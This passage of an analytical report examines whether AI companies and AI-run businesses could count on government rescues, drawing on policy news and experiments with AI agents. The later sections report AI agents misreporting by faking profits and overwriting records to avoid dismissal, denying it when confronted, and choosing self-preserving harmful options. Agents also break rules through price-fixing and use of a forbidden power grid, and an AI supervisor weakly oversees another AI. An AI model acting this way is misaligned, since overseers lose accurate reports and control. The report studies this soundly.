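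On 5 November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the federal government could guarantee companies' financing of chips for data centres. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly." She expected such a guarantee to "really drop the cost of the financing", according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). A guarantee would lower that cost, but as the earlier loan example showed, it also leads firms to accept worse projects.

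Friar soon withdrew the suggestion and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. On 6 November Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions. Sacks ruled out a federal bailout of AI the same day. On 7 November, in Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025), unnamed officials said the idea was not under consideration.

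The tax credit and the loan guarantee would affect a budget constraint differently. The credit is worth 35 per cent of what a company invests, whether or not the investment succeeds. A company that made a loss could not claim more, so its constraint could stay hard, but it might still overinvest. A data centre that cost 100 would cost its owner only 65 after the credit, so the owner would build it for an expected return of 70. The country would lose money unless the data centre brought others benefits worth at least 30.

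A loan guarantee pays out only when the borrower fails, so it softens the budget constraint directly. Lehane's letter sought guarantees for suppliers and manufacturers. Altman's denial covered OpenAI's own data centres, and Warren noted that it did not rule out guarantees for the whole industry, which would benefit OpenAI.

Because of the commitment problem, the denials are weak evidence about what would happen if a large developer failed. The people who made them may also have left office by then. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) already described Sacks as a former official seven months later. Friar's remark shows only that a senior executive wanted a guarantee, which is different from expecting a rescue without one.

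In an earlier letter, dated 18 November, Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the state would have to step in (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). A firm can gain by making its own closure expensive. But OpenAI also needed more computing power than it could pay for, and its suppliers had money to invest, so it would have had reason to sign the same contracts even if it expected no rescue.

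### Proposed government stakes

In 2026 the discussion moved from guarantees to government ownership. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that OpenAI first approached the White House about a government stake more than a year before the proposal became public. The table separates completed government deals from proposals and remarks.

| Date | Stake | Status |
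|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | US Steel: a "golden share" with a veto over plant closures | Completed |
| August 2025 | 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel | Completed |
| February 2026 | Shares in Anthropic for MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi | Completed |
| May 2026 | Shares in nine quantum-computer developers | Completed |
| June 2026 | Half the shares of leading US AI companies, paid as a tax | Bill in the Senate |
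| July 2026 | 5 per cent of OpenAI | Offer reported, early talks |
| September 2026 | Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic | Remark by President Trump |

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the tax and wanted the shares to go into a public fund that would pay dividends to Americans. The Miami Herald reported that Republicans were sceptical and that the proposal would face difficulty in Congress. Trump preferred voluntary stakes and told reporters on 5 June that a partnership between the public and the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

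On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. A source told Reuters reporters Freifeld and Alper that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake.

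In an interview with TIME on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). At that point, there was no agreed price or bill from the administration, and no company had handed over shares.

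Owning a stake in a company does not oblige the government to rescue it, because a shareholder can lose its whole investment and owes the company nothing more. A 5 per cent stake would also give the government little financial reason to intervene. If a rescue cost 30 billion and preserved shares worth 20 billion, the government's 5 per cent would be worth 1 billion. With the half that Sanders proposed, its shares would be worth 10 billion, still far less than the rescue cost.

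The political effect could be larger. Axios describes the idea of putting the shares into investment accounts for American households. If millions of voters owned a little of OpenAI, a government that let it fail would have to explain their losses. A fund that owned shares in every major developer would reduce this pressure, because a failed developer's customers would mostly move to another in the fund.

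Lenders may take a government stake in an AI developer as a sign that the government would rescue it, even if the government intends no such promise. Even if they are wrong, that belief could let the developer borrow more cheaply and build more. Researchers could test for this by comparing interest rates on AI companies' bonds before and after a stake, as they have done for Chinese state firms, but no AI company has yet made such a deal with the US government.

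A government can also help a company it partly owns without paying anything. When OpenAI made its reported offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in such decisions. If the government let a struggling developer release a risky model to earn more revenue, the public would bear the risk, and the decision would meet this report's definition of a rescue.

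The completed deals differ in how close they come to a promise of support. Trump described the Intel stake as something the government received in return for helping, according to CEOInterviews' *Donald Trump on government equity stakes* (2026). Intel's shares have since risen by nearly 400 per cent, during a general rise in chip stocks. That gain may make officials more willing to do similar deals. US Steel's golden share does not commit the government to pay for anything. But if the government uses it to stop the company from closing a plant that loses money, it becomes a policy burden of the kind Tan and Lin described.

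Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, helped lead a funding round for Anthropic. The fund aims to manage more than $100 billion, so it could probably afford to invest more if Anthropic ran into trouble. Abu Dhabi would have less reason than the United States to protect American jobs or security, but it might pay to protect its own investment.

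People also disagree about why developers would offer shares. OpenAI presented its offer as a way to share the gains from AI with the public, while investors told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that developers may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If so, they hope a stake will make help more likely, but this would soften their budget constraints only to the extent that managers believed help would come.

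### AI debt and the financial system

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought this made trouble in one place more likely to spread.

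The Bank warned about how large and widespread losses could be, but it did not predict a rescue. The largest cloud companies have profitable businesses besides AI, so their lenders can expect repayment even if the data centres disappoint. The partners that borrowed mainly to serve a single developer have less other income to repay their debts. If losses threatened banks and pension funds, however, a government might find it expensive to do nothing, whatever it had said about AI companies. It could lend to the whole financial system, which would also help AI companies.

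*The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) describes a less visible route to a rescue. Private credit companies, which lend outside the banking system, own many AI-related assets. Many of these companies belong to private equity firms that also own life insurers, and Dayen argues that these firms dump bad loans on the insurers. If a US life insurer becomes insolvent, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders. Losses on AI loans could therefore reach the guaranty funds without any politician voting for a bailout.

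The guaranty funds would rescue policyholders, however, and only up to a cap, commonly $250,000 for an annuity. The data centre company that took out the loan could still go bankrupt, and its shareholders could lose everything. The budget constraint is softened mainly on the lender's side, because customers have less reason to ask what an insurer does with their money if they expect the fund to repay them. The funds generally collect money from the surviving insurers after a failure, in proportion to their business, so a reckless insurer pays no more in advance than a careful one.

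This could lower the cost of AI borrowing even if no developer knew about the guaranty funds. The size of the effect depends on how many AI loans the life insurers hold and how well regulators supervise the insurers. Dayen shows that the effect is possible, but it would take figures on both factors to show that it is important.

### State-financed computing centres in China

China is a more familiar case because local governments and state-owned firms have paid for many AI data centres directly. Caiwei Chen (2025) reported in *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused* that developers and local governments had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. At least 150 of the new centres were operating by the end of 2024. Chinese media estimated that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was unused.

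Reuters similarly reported in *China plans network to sell surplus computing power in crackdown on data centre glut* (2025) that some centres were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. Both estimates date from 2025 and come from industry sources rather than a full count. Demand for AI has grown considerably since then.

Idle chips can result from a bad forecast. Many of the centres were in remote provinces with cheap electricity, which suited training models. Demand then shifted towards running finished models for users, which works better close to large cities. Private investors made this mistake too. Chen found that other investors were attracted by cheap land and subsidized power, which can cause overinvestment even if nobody expects a rescue.

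Later events reveal more about budget constraints. Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, compared with 11 in 2023, so local governments did not finish everything they had started or announced. At the same time, the central government was planning a national network to sell the spare capacity. The network would amount to a rescue if it made state agencies buy computing power they do not need, because they would be covering the centres' losses, and the next local government to plan a data centre would have less reason to check who wants to use it. It would not be a rescue if it only helped centres find customers at market prices.

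### Evidence that AI companies can fail

Character.AI, which let users talk to chatbots that played fictional characters, was once worth more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Google had licensed its technology and hired its founders in 2024, but did not prevent the bankruptcy. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform at auction, subject to court approval.

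The company announced that the service would keep running under its new owner. This supports Sacks's view that a product can survive its developer's failure, which weakens one reason for a rescue. But Character.AI is a poor guide to what would happen to OpenAI. It was small, no government regarded it as strategic, and it faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, which any rescuer would have had to consider.

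Investors in AI have also taken large losses. Dayen reports that the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had bet heavily on AI shares and was worth $45 billion at its peak, lost 67 per cent in July 2026 and sold nearly all its stocks to a private trading firm. Investors who saw this had good reason to believe they could lose their own money.

The leading developers may never need a rescue, because their revenue is growing quickly. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, when OpenAI's alone had been about $20 billion at the end of 2025. Commitments that looked reckless to Warren in January may have looked much more reasonable by the summer. Revenue does not measure how soft a developer's budget constraint is, though, and a developer with fast-growing sales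 may commit to even more spending.

Politicians in both American parties oppose bailouts. Warren, a Democrat, wanted assurances that taxpayers would not pay while executives and shareholders kept the profits, and Sacks, on the Republican side, ruled out a bailout altogether. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for help if the market collapses. Preparing early makes sense because a government has more freedom to plan an orderly closure before one is imminent. Opposition from both parties should make managers and lenders less confident of a rescue, but it does not guarantee that the government will refuse one. The British government, for example, kept covering British Steel's losses for years after its own deadline.

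## Whether an AI-run organization could escape budget discipline

An AI-run organization could escape budget discipline, as Hungary's state-owned firms did, if four premises held:

1. Its supporter would lose more by refusing a rescue than by paying for one.
2. The AI system in charge anticipates this when it decides what to spend.
3. The system's objective favours survival or growth, or competition among such organizations rewards those that pursue them.
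4. Nobody except the supporter can force the organization to close.

The first two premises together describe a soft budget constraint. A drive to survive or grow can then lead to overinvestment, unless a creditor, landlord or court steps in. The businesses that AI systems have run so far are mostly vending machines, shops and cafés. They offer some evidence on each premise but do not test all four together.

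### Who loses when an AI-run business closes

In the earlier example, a state development bank refinanced a poor, half-finished project because it also counted what the manager would gain from finishing and lose from closure. If an AI system runs the project and there are no human workers, the bank has to consider only the money. Refinancing then yields 30 and closure yields 40, so the bank closes the project.

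Now suppose that customers or government agencies depend on the finished service, and that it is worth 25 to them beyond what they pay.

| After the first 100 | Refinance | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Money returned | 130 | 40 |
| Cost of the second round | −100 | 0 |
| Total if nobody depends on the business | 30 | 40 |
| Value to dependent customers | 25 | 0 |
| Total if customers depend on it | 55 | 40 |

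The bank would now rescue the business. Over both rounds, the project costs 200 and produces 155 in money and service, so it loses 45 and should never have started. With these figures, the bank rescues any business whose closure would cost its customers more than 10, but the project is worth starting only if it gives them at least 70.

AI can therefore remove a government's motive to rescue an organization to save jobs, while strengthening its motive to keep a service running. A minister who lets a shipyard close has to face the workers who lose their jobs, whereas an AI-run payroll service may employ almost nobody. But if that service pays the staff of forty hospitals that have let their own payroll clerks go, its failure would quickly become a political problem.

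Customers depend less on a business if they can switch to another. If a competitor could give them 16 of the 25, closure would be worth 56 in all and refinancing 55, so the bank would close the business after all. Rules that let customers move their data to another provider could harden the budget constraint without any promise from the supporter.

Today's AI-run shops have human workers. Several of these shops belong to Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs formally employs the staff of its San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay. If that guarantee outlasts the shop, closure would hurt the workers less.

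A supporter may also have its own reasons to keep a loss-making business open. According to SFist (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the shop and told the AI agent to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, though the founders did not expect it to be lucrative. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Keeping it open could still make sense for Andon Labs if the publicity and research are worth more than the losses. But the agent would have little reason to economize if it learned that its supporter would pay regardless of sales.

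### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that markets and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Firms need workers and customers with wages to spend, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems take over this work, people lose influence even if each system does exactly what its owner asks. The paper compares the result to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and so can give their citizens less attention.

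A firm with few employees gives politicians fewer jobs to protect, which makes it easier to refuse a rescue. But a government that collected much of its revenue from AI-run firms would find it hard to let a large one fail, and citizens who objected to paying for the rescue would have less power to stop it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that hand decisions over to AI systems to outcompete firms that keep close human control. The AI-run firms would grow because they cover their costs, even under fully hard budget constraints, so much of the paper's argument does not depend on rescues. Soft budgets might even slow the change by keeping human-run firms open after they had lost to AI-run competitors, much as they kept surplus workers employed in Chinese state firms.

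*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI-run organizations would be most likely to need a rescue if progress or funding stalled. Their competitive advantage would then matter less and their customers' dependence on them more.

### Whether AI systems count on a rescue

An AI system must understand its own finances and its backer's incentives to anticipate a rescue. Early experiments cast doubt on whether AI systems can understand their own finances.

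In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in an Anthropic office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs charged it by the hour for physical work such as restocking. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces the agent's instructions, which described a hard budget constraint under which the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

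The agent lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers talked it into discounts. It announced that it would end the discount codes, then started offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

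A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes what happened after Anthropic switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Its backers were no less willing to help than before, so the improvement suggests that poor information and eagerness to please had caused most of the losses.

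Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with total sales of more than $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened. One AI agent held a "happy hour" in which it priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. When someone questioned whether this was viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs that the orders would cost about $493,000 and had brought in $40, and asked whether to revise some of them to avoid insolvency. It eventually cancelled orders.

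The agent's request resembles a Hungarian manager's trip to the ministry, except that the agent asked for advice rather than money. It asked only after the damage was done, and nothing in the exchange suggests that it held the sale because it expected help.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), which tests models in a simulated vending business, includes a case where an agent did nearly the opposite of what an organization bent on survival would do. The agent could not stock its machine, so it searched for a support team that did not exist and sent an urgent appeal to imaginary executives. When no help came, it declared the business closed, and later it protested that the simulation was still charging it fees.

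#### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs also owns a café in Stockholm, where human baristas make the coffee and an AI agent called Mona manages nearly everything else. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported in June that the café had 18,486 kronor left of the 300,000 (about $28,000) it had started with less than three months earlier. Mona told the reporter, "We have to make money because otherwise we cannot survive."

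Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human*, puts the starting budget lower, at just over $21,000, and reports that much of it went on one-time setup costs. The agent also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café. Andon Labs blamed the agent's limited memory, which made it forget what it had already ordered, though the orders resemble the hoarding that Kornai described in socialist firms.

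The café was still operating in November. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running the AI model cost as much as the day's revenue or more. Because the café had so little money left in June, it had probably received more by November, or somebody else was paying some of its bills. If so, its backer had softened the budget constraint in practice, whatever the agent said about survival.

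The agent that runs Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, has made similar statements. It told Sherwood News that the store's success or failure "is on me", though it has a board of advisers at Andon Labs. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's site, the agent wrote that it asks the board when it runs into broken tools, missing capabilities or strategic uncertainties. A model can write sensibly about money without acting on it, so its spending is better evidence than its statements.

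#### How well AI systems manage money

The current version of the simulated test is harder, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs the business for a simulated year five times, and its score is the average amount of money it has at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

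Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competition between three models in August 2026. The models competed with one another for customers, so this figure is not directly comparable with the human estimate. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five AI agents on a network of vending machines, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of them did worse than a program that followed simple inventory rules.

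These results suggest that an AI-run business losing money today is more likely to be badly run than counting on a rescue. That could change quickly, since models are improving fast, and judging whether a backer would cover its losses is much easier than running a café.

### Survival, growth and misconduct

An AI system told to maximize its own balance would accept the losing project in the earlier investment example if it thought the chance of rescue was above one in four. It could therefore overinvest without valuing survival or growth for its own sake.

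The owner could instead instruct the system to count the backer's losses as its own. However likely a rescue was, it would then not make the project attractive. This is an advantage over a human manager, whose private benefits an owner cannot remove by instruction. But Project Vend shows that a model may not follow its instructions very well, since its agent was told to make a profit and gave away a metal cube.

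Andon Labs found that its vending agents often tried to expand into new markets but never refused maintenance or shutdown. According to Lichtenberg, another of the company's agents refused when a Fortune journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. But the journalist was a customer, and a shop manager shouldn't close the business just because a customer asks.

#### Agents under threat

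Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, tested what AI agents do when a company's losses threaten their own position. They gave four models the job of financial manager. Each model read the company's accounts, calculated its profit and reported the result to the board. The instructions warned that consecutive losses would lead to the model's dismissal and indicated that its work might not be fully monitored. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. There were five runs for each model, or 20 in all:

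| Year | Company's result | Runs with a faked profit | Runs with overwritten records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 | 7 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 | 9 |

When the researchers confronted the models with evidence of what they had done, three of the four denied it.

A manager can escape a hard budget constraint without a rescue by faking a profit, because a backer who sees a profit has no reason to close the business. The threat of dismissal was the same in all five years, so the table shows how the models reacted to losses under that threat, but not how many would have faked a profit without it.

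Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 invented dilemmas, in which the safe choice might lead to the model's shutdown and the risky one would protect it at society's expense. Each model had to write one line of thought for users and another that would stay hidden. In the hidden version, GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 92.7 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never did, though it refused to answer in about two-thirds of cases. Asking for a hidden thought may itself encourage a model to play a villain.

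In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten AI models invest in internet memes and earn points according to how a simulated audience received them. In the high-pressure version, an agent had to reach a financial target to stay in the market. This threat raised the share of harmful memes that agents chose, such as those with slurs or fabricated claims, by an average of 14.83 percentage points compared with a version without it. The share rose for all ten models, starting in the first round, before they had made any losses.

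Sakib and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the rule that agents could be eliminated, rather than to threatening language. Return on investment fell in six of the ten models, so the threat did not reliably make the agents better investors. Self-preservation may not fully explain the change. When three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they chose harmful memes even more often, by 9.1 points on average.

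Other simulations give mixed results. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents based on one Qwen model shared a battery fairly while it lasted, then all turned to a forbidden power grid as soon as it ran out. This is perhaps the closest any of these experiments comes to a soft budget, because the agents covered a shortfall with resources that were not theirs. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), danger made agents less likely to carry out their assigned task, but in many trials they kept searching for energy together until they all died.

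Agents also break rules to raise profits when nobody threatens to close them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. The model's reasoning often mentioned that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently with real customers. If it behaved the same way, a hard budget would give such a model more reason to overcharge them.

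#### Selection without anticipation

Rescues could also favour reckless organizations even if no AI system expects to be rescued. Suppose there are 100 cautious AI-run shops, which neither close nor expand, and 100 bold ones, which each take on a project every year with an even chance of success. After a success, the owner opens another shop run by the same system. Without rescues, the 50 bold shops that fail close and the 50 that succeed each add one, so there are still 100 bold shops. If backers rescue the failures, there are 150 bold shops after one year and 225 after two, compared with 100 cautious ones.

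Strictly speaking, this is not a soft budget constraint, because nobody in the example expects a rescue. But the overinvestment would be the same, and a researcher who only searched the systems' reasoning for signs that they expected a rescue would miss it.

Owners can interrupt this process by choosing a different system. Andon Labs replaced Google's Gemini, the original manager of the Stockholm café, with an OpenAI model to compare how the two ran the business. Whether an AI system stays in use is therefore separate from whether its organization stays in business, and a café can stay open after its owners replace a model that ruined its finances.

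### Spending caps and outside creditors

There is a good case that AI-run organizations will be easier to discipline than those run by people. An owner can meter an AI system's spending, cap it in advance and switch the system off within minutes. In Project Vend, the agent had no access to a payment interface, so a human had to approve each purchase. At another of Andon Labs' machines, customers impersonated an employee and persuaded the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody lost money, because a human still had to place the order and never placed it.

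A spending cap is weak because whoever sets it can usually raise it. An agent with a cap of 100 can spend all of it and leave a project half-finished, and its owner then faces the same decision as the development bank. The owner can easily switch the system off, but still has to decide whether to write off the project and what to do about the customers who depend on it.

Metering helps most if it reveals a problem early. The example project costs 200 in total and produces 155 in money and service. If closing it always recovers 40 per cent of what the owner has spent, then after spending *x*, the owner gets 155 − (200 − *x*), or *x* − 45, from finishing and 0.4*x* from closing.

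| Already spent | Value of finishing | Value of closing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 20 |
| 75 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 55 | 40 |

An owner who discovers the problem before spending 75 will close the project, and one who discovers it later will pay to finish it. A cap of 50 with an honest review at that point would therefore work without a promise to enforce it, because the owner would want to. But a meter records only the agent's spending, and the owner also needs to know whether the project is any good. If the agent fakes its reports, as in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the owner may not find out in time to refuse more money.

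#### An AI system as the supervisor

Using a second AI system to control the first may not help much. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic put the shopkeeper under an AI "chief executive" that had to approve its financial decisions. The shopkeeper gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts and half as many free items. But the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more revenue than discounts did.

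Closing one channel left others open, as in Hungary. Anthropic noted that the supervisor and the shopkeeper were the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Strict procedures, such as making the shopkeeper check costs before quoting a price, helped more.

A law could stop owners from raising caps too easily, but it would be hard to enforce. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on how far AI systems may act alone or own assets, and warn that the more value such limits sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. That incentive is especially strong when a cap would close a business many people depend on.

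#### Who else could force closure

AI-run businesses can fail. According to Slashdot, a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the AI agent running it into giving away all its stock.

For now, outsiders have little reason to close Andon Labs' shops. The company signed the San Francisco lease and employs the staff, so the landlord and workers can seek payment from it even if the shop sells nothing. Having one company as owner, employer and backer suits an experiment, but it removes most of the outside pressure a small business normally faces. If Andon Labs itself ran out of money, the shops would probably close too.

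A larger AI-run firm would probably borrow from several lenders and buy from many suppliers, any of which could sue it over an unpaid debt. Separate lenders may also be less willing to fund a second round, as in the Dewatripont–Maskin model, so the fourth premise is weakest for firms with many independent creditors.

Kulveit and colleagues mention a more extreme possibility, that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves". Such a system would have no owner to switch it off, but it would still need computing power and electricity. A provider could cut it off for not paying its bills, unless the provider was also its supporter, as an AI developer could be.

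### How to test the effect of expected rescue

The experiments described here vary the threat to the agent, its resources or the model that runs it. None varies the chance that someone else will cover a loss, so none shows whether AI systems invest more when they expect a rescue.

A direct test could use the project from the earlier investment example, which costs 100 and is equally likely to return 160 or 20. Before deciding whether to invest, an agent would read the records of twenty similar businesses that had failed under the same backer. The backer would have rescued none of them in the first version of the test, two in the second, ten in the third and eighteen in the fourth. An agent that understood the records and cared only about its own balance should reject the project in the first two versions and accept it in the last two.

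The experiment would need several comparisons to show what caused any difference:

- **A fixed grant.** Some agents would receive 20 in advance, whether or not they invested. This equals the expected payment from a backer that rescues half of all failures. If the grant also made agents invest, having more money might explain the result.
- **Replacement of the agent.** In some versions, the backer would rescue the business but replace the AI system. This would show whether the agent responds to the survival of the business or to its own.
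- **A different objective.** Some agents would have instructions to count the backer's losses as their own. If they still invested more as rescue became more likely, changing the objective would not be enough to harden the budget.

If agents invested just as often when the backer had rescued nobody, their overinvestment would reflect poor judgment rather than an expectation of rescue. Five runs per model, as in several of the studies above, would be too few to distinguish the two. Researchers would need roughly 100 runs of each version to detect a rise from 30 to 50 per cent in the share of agents that invest.

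Simulation awareness is harder to deal with. An agent that believes the money is imaginary may gamble with it, or it may suspect a test and behave unusually well. Repeating the experiment with small sums of real money would help, and this is feasible because Andon Labs and similar companies already give agents real accounts.

### Signs to watch

Until researchers run such a test, the behaviour of real AI-run organizations can offer clues. As with state-owned firms, each clue also has an innocent explanation.

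| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated refinancing | The backer planned from the start to pay in stages | Whether the business met targets set before each payment |
| Expansion after losses | The losses came from setup costs or a fault that has been fixed | Whether the newest sites cover their own costs |
| A spending cap that keeps rising | Demand is growing | Whether increases follow higher sales or overspending |
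| Unpaid bills for computing | Ordinary trade credit or a billing dispute | Whether the provider gives the same terms to customers in which it has no stake |
| Customers who can no longer switch | The service works well and has replaced older systems | Whether the business makes it needlessly hard to move data |
| Bad news that arrives only after most of the money is gone | An honest forecasting error | Whether independent records match the agent's reports |

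Project Vend showed the second sign when it expanded from San Francisco to New York and London after a loss-making start. The innocent explanation is convincing here, because Anthropic expanded it after employees in other offices wanted machines too, and the business later became more profitable. The Stockholm café is a less clear case. Much of its early loss came from setup costs, but those don't explain why its running costs still often exceeded its sales in November.

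A single sign of a soft budget constraint is weak evidence, and the order of events matters more than the number of signs. An organization that overspends, receives help and then takes on larger risks may have learned to expect a rescue, while one that cuts its costs after receiving help probably has not. To tell the difference, an observer would need several years of records, including the reasons the AI system gave for each investment before the outcome was known.

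Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI systems spend without human supervision and what share of major corporate decisions they make. Both figures would also rise if profitable, well-run firms automated their management, so they would be more useful alongside a record of who covered any losses at AI-run organizations.
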